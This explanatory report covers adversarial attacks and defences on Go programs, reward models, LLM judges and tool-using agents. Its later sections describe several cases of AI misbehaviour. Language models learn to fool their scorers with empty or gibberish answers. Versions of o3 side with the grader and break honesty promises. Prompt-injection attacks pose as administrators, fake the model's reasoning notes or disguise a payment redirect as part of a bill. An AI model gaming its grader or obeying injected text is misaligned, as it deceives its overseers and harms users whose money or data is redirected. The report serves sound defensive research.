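In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to zero, and the latest cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 attacker for another 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network. After this training, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits by getting KataGo to form a larger, oblong loop.

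### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Each of these patches covered attacks that researchers or players had already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore alternately trained a defender and an attacker over several rounds, starting from the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, they first trained the defender until its win rate against the current attacker stopped rising. Games against that attacker made up 18% of the training games, and the rest were self-play to preserve the defender's general skill. They then froze the defender and trained the attacker against it.

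In every round, the defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, and it kept its resistance to the earlier ones. But after nine rounds, a new attacker beat the final defender in 90% of games, presumably again at a shallow search, since it won 59% at 4,096 visits. The new attacker's training, counted from the beginning, had used 26% of the defender's total.

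That attacker was developed alongside the defender, so the researchers also trained two others without exposing them to the earlier defenders. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits. Both used new kinds of loop, one of them held together by links that are normally strong. The variants are much the same to a human player, and someone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the others.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days used to train the defenders. Defending against a known attack thus takes far less compute than finding a new one. Adversarial training of an image classifier generates new attacks for every batch, whereas the Go defender was trained against only nine attackers. The same method might work far better with a much faster way to train varied attackers.

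The defence also cost some ordinary playing strength. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network beat the final defender in 66% of games.

### A different kind of network

In KataGo's convolutional network, each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, but recognising a large loop requires information from across the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore replaced the network with a vision transformer, in which every layer can relate distant points directly. They trained it from scratch on self-play games for 563 GPU-days. With deep search, it reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

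The original cyclic attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against the transformer-based Go program at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. It also beat a convolutional network trained in the same way for comparison, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had more encouraging results in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games of the cyclic attacker, the attack's likelihood of success by their measure was 23.9% against this network, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional one. However, they did not train a new attacker against it, and KataGo's patched networks also did well against the old attacker until someone retrained it.

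### What the defences gained

The table gives the win rates Tseng and colleagues report for attackers at several search depths. The computing figures cover everything that went into each program, including the earlier versions it was developed from.

| Defended program | Attacker | Attacker's computing, as a share of the program's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
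| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic, from an early attacker | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
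| After nine rounds | New cyclic, from the original attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The transformer's 467% mostly reflects how little training that program had, rather than the strength of the defence. Retraining the attacker took 409 GPU-days, somewhat less than the 563 spent training the program. The 9% for the May 2024 network overstates the compute needed by anyone who already has the 2023 attacker, because the extra 293 GPU-days come to less than 1% of what was used to train that network.

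Defended programs were harder to beat when they searched deeply. After about 500 GPU-days, one of the new attackers was winning over 60% of games against the nine-round defender at 256 visits, a rate the original attacker had taken longer to reach against undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits the new attacker never won more than a few percent of games, whereas the original had reached 97%. The nine rounds therefore helped little when the program searched briefly but a good deal when it searched deeply. The final attacker of the series showed that the protection was incomplete even at deep search, though it had used more than three times as much computing as the original.

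Longer search alone is a weak defence. The original attacker still won 82% of 50 games when undefended KataGo searched a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Wang and colleagues note that ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Longer search works better against the gift attack. Wu attributes this to the attack's short length, since the whole mistake plays out within two or three moves and the search soon reaches positions where the damage is clear.

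A defender also can't easily predict which attacks will survive deeper search. The final attacker of the nine-round series and the two new attackers all trained against opponents using at most 512 visits. The final attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, while the two new ones were already weak at 4,096. Training can also stall for a long time and then suddenly succeed, as the original attacker's did after a few hundred GPU-days. The 4% and 5% in the table may therefore be low because the researchers stopped training too soon.

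### Why an easy case was hard

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it seemed unusually favourable to the defender. Go programs far outplay people, whereas image classifiers and language models struggle to surpass people even on ordinary inputs. The attacker can choose only from a limited set of legal moves. Because Go is a contest, resisting an opponent should not conflict with playing well. The defenders also knew to look for a single type of attack, which people can explain to a novice. Finally, the rules determine who has won, whereas the correct label for an altered tiny photograph can be in doubt.

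Before anyone had tested a transformer, Wu offered an explanation based on convolution in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. To evaluate whether a group is safe, the network has to estimate its liberties, but it can pass information only between neighbouring points. Each stone could naturally add its own liberties to the count arriving from one neighbour and pass the total to the next. This works for a chain with two ends, but in a closed loop the count can go round again, so a group with four liberties seems to have eight or twelve and looks safe when it is in danger. Wu found that breaking the loop while leaving the rest of the fight intact consistently corrected the network's evaluation.

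That evidence shows that the loop matters, but since the transformer also failed, convolution is unlikely to be the main reason programs misjudge it. Tseng and colleagues concede that a deeper transformer might do better. They doubt that a slightly deeper one would, because theirs also misjudged a loop on an 11 × 11 board, where it had much less to process.

They suggest self-play as the likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may never explore the positions that would expose a shared mistake. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable loops arise in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. The network's judgement of many loops changed dramatically within two months of the developers adding games with such loops, as a few tenths of a percent of its training games, which also suggests that it had rarely seen them before. In the transformer experiment,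 programs also became more vulnerable to the cyclic attack as self-play made them stronger.

The argument still relies partly on elimination. The Go programs known to be vulnerable all learned in broadly similar ways. Tseng and colleagues list training against a varied population of opponents among the methods worth trying, but they did not test whether it would prevent the problem.

Rarity also can't explain everything, because the defended networks were trained on many loops and still lost to new ones. In later comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that loops vary in their size, in the liberties of each group involved, in whether the group inside can survive, and in much else, so the number of combinations is enormous. Ordinary fights vary as much, but self-play produces plenty of them. The network doesn't apply enough of what it learns from them to fights involving loops, which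 leaves many gaps for attackers to find. The most plausible account combines too little variety in training with poor generalisation, and a few more patches of the same kind would not fix either problem.

### KataGo since May 2024

The attack that achieved 75% and 56% win rates against the May 2024 network is the latest published result for an attacker trained against a current KataGo network. The KataGo project released a larger and stronger design that month, but Tseng and colleagues left it out because it would have required changes to their software.

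KataGo's training has continued since. The update log on its site lists a strong new network in March 2026 and a much larger one in April, which the project began to use for self-play. It lists no test against a trained attacker. KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions, in an April 2025 note on a very small network, that Go networks in general are weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races.

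KataGo lost a match to the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, in July 2026, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Shin won 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. He had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds. The report describes Shin avoiding fights and steadily securing territory in that game, which is very different from a cyclic attack. The match therefore provides little evidence about KataGo's resistance to spoofing, though it provides some about its ordinary strength under a handicap.

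In summer 2026 KataGo also released a network design based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but doesn't mention cyclic positions. The earlier transformer's failure is a reason to doubt the new one, although the earlier program was far weaker and had never been trained on cyclic positions.

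## Reward models: when the system being trained fools its own scorer

Researchers had to train an opponent specifically to attack KataGo, but training a language model can produce an attack on a reward model without anyone intending one. The reward model is a learned predictor that scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. Some answers score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. Training uses only the score, so it reinforces both.

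### Fitting a scorer to comparisons

Developers use reward models because no formula measures how helpful an answer is, and a language model writes too many answers during training for people to read. They collect a limited number of comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. They then fit the reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, to those choices.

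The standard method is a form of logistic regression based on a 1952 model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

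Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the software returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the software adjusts the language model's own weights so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the usual objective as

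average score − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The constant β sets how heavily training penalises that movement. For best-of-n selection, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for 100 answers.

In threat-model terms, the optimiser is a black-box attacker with as many tries as the developer will pay for. A limit on KL divergence acts like a perturbation budget, but it restricts the whole distribution of answers rather than the change to any single answer.

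### The best of 100 answers

Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to a question. Each answer has a true quality, and the reward model makes an error in scoring it. Quality and error are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is their sum, so it has variance 2 and standard deviation about 1.41.

The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning score averages about 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average, about 1.77. With a perfect scorer, the winner's quality would average 2.51. Selection by score therefore achieves 71% of the possible improvement, but the winning score overstates that improvement by a factor of two.

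*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normally distributed errors. The share of the gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of quality plus the variance of error. If the errors were twice as large, the winner's score would average 5.61, but its quality only 1.12.

With normal errors that are independent of quality, a longer search still finds better answers on average. This can change if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose one answer in 1,000 hits a flaw in the reward model that adds at least 10 points to its score. Half of these bonuses exceed 20 points, a quarter exceed 40, and so on. The other errors stay as they were.

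| Answers to choose from | Winner's average quality, normal errors | Winner's average quality, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.02 |

With 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one hits the flaw, and such an answer wins regardless of its quality. With 10,000 answers, about ten hit it, and the one with the largest bonus nearly always wins. The winning score is then enormous, but the answer is no better on average than one picked at random.

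Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. If scoring errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average quality of answers above a score threshold falls back to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. They also prove that a KL penalty may not prevent the problem. A model can make its average score arbitrarily high, with almost no increase in KL divergence, by behaving almost exactly as before and very occasionally writing an answer with an extreme score.

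In their tests, two open reward models mostly appeared to have light tails. A search for text that would earn extreme scores from one of them found only modest gains, on text the language model would almost never write. But their guarantee of good results under light tails also assumes that error is independent of quality, and they say real reward models seem to violate this assumption.

### The rise and fall of true quality

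Gao and colleagues measured what happens with real networks. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" scorer in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against a proxy and checked the results with the gold scorer.

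As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score to two curves. With d as the square root of KL, the gain over the original model was

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly it falls off later. For best-of-n selection, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), so halving β would double both the distance to the peak and its height. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

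Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size learned little. Making the language model larger hardly changed the KL at which quality peaked. A KL penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the quality reached at a given KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

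Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training comparisons, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. The loan formula has the same fault when it gives 82 points to an applicant with no income and fourteen credit cards. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, since they would only slow the improvement.

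### More data and repeated retraining

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold scorer had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions.

They found that the peak gain in true quality grows roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. The formula fitted well for every proxy size, and when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fits about equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain. The evidence that returns diminish sharply is much stronger, since curves proportional to M or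 √M fitted far worse.

Aouad and colleagues also derive the formula from a simplified model of the problem, in which the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Each tenfold increase in data therefore allows the language model to move only a fixed amount further.

Comparisons of a language model's latest answers can be more useful than more comparisons of its older ones, because they cover what the model has recently learned to write. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with small models. In each round they collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model and optimised the language model again. Over-optimisation decreased, and keeping the data from all earlier rounds worked much better than the alternatives. But most methods gained little after three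 rounds, and slight over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Language models that had over-optimised early often failed to recover if the next round started from them. Restarting each round from the original model was safer but discarded useful progress. Retraining had also left the Go programs vulnerable to new attacks, though they still resisted old ones. For the language models, the gap between proxy and gold scores at least shrank.

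### Adding more scorers

Averaging several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the variance of the average error of J scorers:

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Here σ² is the variance of one scorer's error and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two scorers. With ρ = 0, four scorers cut the variance to a quarter. In one audit, however, four scorers reduced the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56.

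In the example with 100 answers, selecting with one scorer gives an average quality of 1.77, and using four independent scorers would raise this to 2.24. Four scorers with a correlation of 0.56 give only 1.94, and an unlimited number at the same correlation would give 2.01. The real correlation may be somewhat lower than 0.56, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned scorer, so any mistake by that scorer looks like an error shared by all the others.

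Disagreement between scorers doesn't reveal these shared errors. If every scorer overrates long answers by two points, the error doesn't make their scores differ. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate a shared error from true quality. A developer therefore needs outside evidence, such as human judgements or answers that software can check.

Another test used school maths problems, whose answers could be checked. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and at least one was right for 37% of the problems. Selecting answers by the average of five scorers gave a right answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than a typical single scorer (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The average also overstated the quality of the chosen answers much less than a single scorer did. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scorers clearly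 improved on the average.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of n unbiased reward models approaches the best possible result at a rate of 1/√n, but notes that the models in real ensembles often share a base model and therefore its errors. A language model trained against such an ensemble can still learn to exploit those errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model on the average judgement of four evaluators from different model families. The trained model's accuracy on maths problems improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

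### Training reward models on attacks

Bukharin and colleagues applied adversarial training to reward models. They trained a language model to write answers that the target reward model scored highly but a second reward model scored very low. Four human annotators then compared these answers with ordinary ones. The target had scored the worse answer higher in 100% of cases for a reward model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, and another to long answers with gibberish in the middle.

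The attacked models differed in design, so these figures don't isolate the effect of size, but they show that a very large reward model can still be easy to fool. A language model judge recognised only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successful, probably because some fooled the judge too.

The defence added about 1,000 of these answers to the training comparisons, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Language models trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional one, and training was also more stable than with ensembles. Their peak quality was only slightly higher. The procedure used 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

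The defence therefore delays the fall but does little to raise the peak. A developer who can't tell exactly when to stop training may find the delay worth the extra computing. The search depends on disagreement between the two reward models, so it can miss errors they share. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, apparently because the attacks were too similar.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), language models trained with adversarially trained reward models moved less far from their starting point, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase the judge's preference further.

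### Empty answers and automatic judges

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges by giving them written instructions. These judges rank models on public benchmarks and provide rewards during training.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested whether an LLM judge would reward a "model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every question. Asking for a high mark hardly ever worked. But a fixed text designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing won 86.5% of comparisons on one popular benchmark, after a correction for length, against 57.5% for the best verified real model. It scored 9.55 out of 10 on another. The researchers created the text without seeing the benchmarks' questions.

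Two simple defences failed. In a test with a small Llama 3 model as the judge, publishing only reworded versions of its instructions did little to help, because texts developed on those versions also worked on the originals. A filter for improbable strings of words missed a version of the text that won 76.8% of comparisons. The judge in the other tests was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how current judges would perform.

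A language model can learn to exploit the same weakness by itself. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The model's answers had shrunk to a few words that introduced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept marking them correct even though it had the right answer for comparison. The researchers then tried ten near-empty answers on many judges. On one set of mixed questions, the most successful of these fooled Qwen2.5-72B 71% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 4%.

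Larger judges were often easier to fool than medium-sized ones. Asking a judge to reason before deciding, or taking the majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions helped considerably.

Zhao and colleagues also retrained two judges, adding 20,000 fragments labelled as wrong to 160,000 ordinary examples. Each fragment was the first sentence of a model-written solution. The new judges accepted almost none of the ten near-empty answers, although the larger one still accepted up to 5% on one set of general questions. The smaller one agreed closely with human graders, so it had not just learned to reject more answers. None of the ten test answers appeared in the training data, which suggests the judges learned something more general than a list of bad answers. However, a fixed set of ten answers is a much weaker test than a language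 model trained to fool the new judge.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared ten judges and found no model family that resisted every attack. The wording of the instructions greatly affected their robustness.

### When a model aims to please its grader

Errors in the scorer and the aims of the model being trained are separate problems. Best-of-n selection exploits errors in the reward model even though the language model has no information about how its outputs are scored. A language model might also try to work out what its grader rewards and do that. If the grader rewarded exactly what the developer wanted, such a model would behave perfectly for as long as it expected to be graded, and no improvement to the scorer would distinguish it from a model with the aims the developer intended.

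Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this aim, which they call reward-seeking. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour followed. The method works like this:

1. Write thousands of fictional documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and train a copy of the model on them.
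2. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks and measure how often each uses the first style.

A model that follows users and a model that follows the grader will change their style in opposite directions between the copies. If the task itself stated the preferences, which would be simpler, the model might recognise a test and behave differently. The researchers checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

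They then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided more with the grader, though the strength of this trend varied between tasks. Preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

One test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. The documents put OpenAI's leadership in conflict with the grader.

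| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any of the documents as in the 87% case. The main change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model honest even when the documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. Its honesty depended much more than the earlier version's on what it thought would earn a reward.

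Learning to exploit a scorer's errors may also make a model more inclined to do what its grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results come mainly from coding tasks and may not hold elsewhere. The researchers can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the document sets favoured the grader, although the flat results for other pairings make a general bias in the method less likely. They worry that penalising a reward-seeking model for bad behaviour may only teach it what graders penalise in that setting. The experiments did not test this, but the possibility is a good reason to measure reward-seeking separately from the reward model's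 accuracy.

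## Language-model agents trained against an automated attacker

A language model can be the target of an attack as well as its source, especially when it works as an agent, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a file system to carry out tasks. In an indirect prompt injection, the agent reads outside material while working and mistakes text in it for an instruction. For example, a user might ask only for a summary of a web page, but the agent might obey text on the page telling it to send the user's passwords to a stranger. In a direct prompt injection, the person chatting with the model types the attack to override the developer's rules.

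If an attacker can change each pixel of an image by at most 8 grey levels, the object usually stays recognisable, so the correct answer doesn't change. Text has no agreed equivalent of this limit. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, rewriting every word can preserve it, and someone who controls a web page can put anything on it. Robust accuracy therefore has no standard definition for agents. Researchers instead set a threat model, which includes where the attacker may write and how many tries it gets. They then report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

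Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that adaptive attacks could defeat twelve published defences, most of them over 90% of the time. OpenAI has since applied adversarial training to language models on a large scale. This method has largely held up for image classifiers.

### Training attacker and defenders together

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker model that OpenAI trained by self-play against a group of defender models. One round works as follows:

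1. The software picks a task, such as answering a question from web pages, and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider's text could appear, such as a search result or the body of an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender reveal a password.
3. The attacker writes an injection, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the text until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
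4. Automatic checks reject any injection that breaks the rules, and the attacker earns nothing for it.
5. The software inserts the final injection into the task, and the defender continues from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models.

The defender has to finish the task, so it can't succeed by refusing everything. To keep the attacks realistic, the rules let the attacker change one tool's response or a few unimportant files, but not the user's instructions or how the tools work. The attacker still knows more than most outsiders would, because it usually sees the user's latest message, and after a trial it sometimes sees everything the defender did.

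When trained against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several pushed it to look for weaknesses specific to each, and injections that fooled one defender often failed on others. Variety also matters for training the defenders. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reported in November that training on more injections had left agents easier to hijack, since a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

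In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared self-play with training against a fixed attacker. Self-play produced the most robust defenders, even when the fixed attacker could revise its injections after seeing the results. The success rate repeatedly rose as the attacker found a new approach and fell as the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker nearly always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the attacker was not just forgetting old tricks as it learned new ones.

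The full-scale attacker, GPT-Red, started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning of a recent OpenAI product. One of its strongest attacks imitates the notes a model writes while reasoning. The defender reads the fake notes in a search result, treats them as its own conclusions and acts on them.

OpenAI tested its attacker, GPT-Red, on a replica of a 2025 competition in which people had tried to hijack agents. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. It also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also made the agent cancel another customer's order.

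### How far robustness rose

OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. To check whether the model had learned more than a list of known attacks, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of injections by how often each had worked, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area of work, such as web search, and all the agentic coding data, in which the model edits and runs software.

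| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | over 50%, and up to 89% |
| GPT-Red's new attacks in the replica competition | over 96% |
| The human attacks from that competition | 100% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | 95.9% (5.2% for GPT-5.1) |

The results in the first row are much lower partly because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked on other models. Errors in the automatic grading also keep scores on some of these tests below 100%. Even so, the model failed on a large share of the hardest unfamiliar cases.

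Indirect attacks remained the larger problem. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports from an August update that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the model, failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections but 3.77% of its indirect ones. The other two versions failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of the indirect injections.

For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that continued training of this kind raised resistance to indirect injections from 96.23% to 99.79%. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%.

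These rates are averages per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once at the earlier failure rate and a 19% chance at the later one. The real chance is lower if failures are concentrated in a few situations, and higher if the attacker learns from each attempt.

Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved". GPT-Red was trained less on injections hidden in images and on multi-turn attacks. OpenAI says the training left the model's ordinary abilities intact. If so, this defence reduces ordinary performance much less than adversarial training has in image classifiers.

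*CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, late 2026) also supports training a defender against an attacker that changes along with it. The attacker favoured injections that the defender noticed too late, so the defender learned from its most dangerous mistakes. Across three benchmarks and two base models, the method cut the attack success rate by 88.5%.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark, tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs, and a substantial share of the attacks worked. Greater capability did not by itself make a model more resistant. Safety filters designed for chat also did poorly against injections hidden in the material an agent works with.

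### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Self-play trains a model to ignore malicious instructions. Another approach is to assume the model will sometimes be fooled and restrict what it can do when that happens.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, splits the work between two language models. One sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the program needs, but can't use tools. Ordinary software records where each piece of information came from and checks every action against a set of rules. An injection can therefore corrupt a value the second model extracts, but can't add a step to the program.

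Three other designs also restrict actions:

- ROPE blocks a sensitive action if a key detail, such as an account number, came from untrusted text instead of the user.
- Progent works out from the user's request which actions to permit, and updates the list as the agent proceeds.
- DRIFT plans the steps in advance and has a language model judge any departure from the plan.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these four defences with six others in *AutoDojo*, a benchmark first published that June and since revised. Their attacker is much simpler than GPT-Red. It starts from known injections, and a language model reviews which ones worked, suggests why the others failed and writes a new version. After six rounds, the attacker keeps the new injection that worked on the most tasks. It receives only the success rate of each injection and isn't told which defence is in use.

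The table shows results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older and easily fooled model. The filters are meant to remove injections before the agent reads them. "Fixed attack" is the injection supplied with an earlier benchmark.

| Defence | Type | Tasks completed when not under attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
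| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restriction | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | Restriction | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | Restriction | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Restriction | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adapted attack sometimes does worse than the fixed one because the benchmark accepts only newly written injections. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher figure is the fairer measure of risk.

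In one example of the filters failing, a user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wanted the money to go to a different account. The PIGuard filter deleted nearly all of the fixed injection, a message addressed to an AI assistant. The adapted version looked like part of the bill. It contained an account number, a one-cent verification fee and a note that the payment details had changed. Nothing in it read like a command, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

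### The cost in useful work

CaMeL resisted attacks best on this benchmark, with attack success between 0% and 1.8% across five models. It also reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of them. The share of tasks completed fell from 66.7% to 26.3% on GPT-4o-mini, and from 89.5% to 38.6% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. One reason may be that a strict rule against paying account numbers found in untrusted files, which would stop the fraud in the bill example, also stops the agent from paying a genuine bill unless the user confirms the number.

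ROPE, which some of the AutoDojo researchers developed, and Progent kept attack success below 10% on GPT-4o-mini and reduced useful work by only a few points. But the reduction depends heavily on the tasks. On a second benchmark with more open-ended work, undefended agents completed 46.7% and 36.7% of the tasks with the two models tested. Agents using ROPE completed 43.3% and 25.0%, and those using Progent completed fewer than 7% with either model. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on this benchmark because it would have required extensive rules written for each application. In an earlier test on the same benchmark, CaMeL had blocked every attack but completed no tasks.

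Ma and colleagues also found that attacks generally worked better when the user left more to the agent. Under the adapted attack, PIGuard failed in 17.3% of cases where the user had spelled out the whole action, such as a change to a particular address, and in 54.2% of cases where the user had asked for something like "do everything on my to-do list". The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only four user tasks, but the pattern makes sense, since an agent told to follow a list can't tell from the request which entries belong there. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE failed in at most 11% of cases for every kind of request on the main benchmark.

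Researchers have begun to extend these designs to groups of agents that pass work to one another. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (October 2026) describes a version of CaMeL by James Peters-Gill and colleagues that let no attacks through on one benchmark. On another benchmark, its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of agents with individual safeguards.

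### Does the last mover always win?

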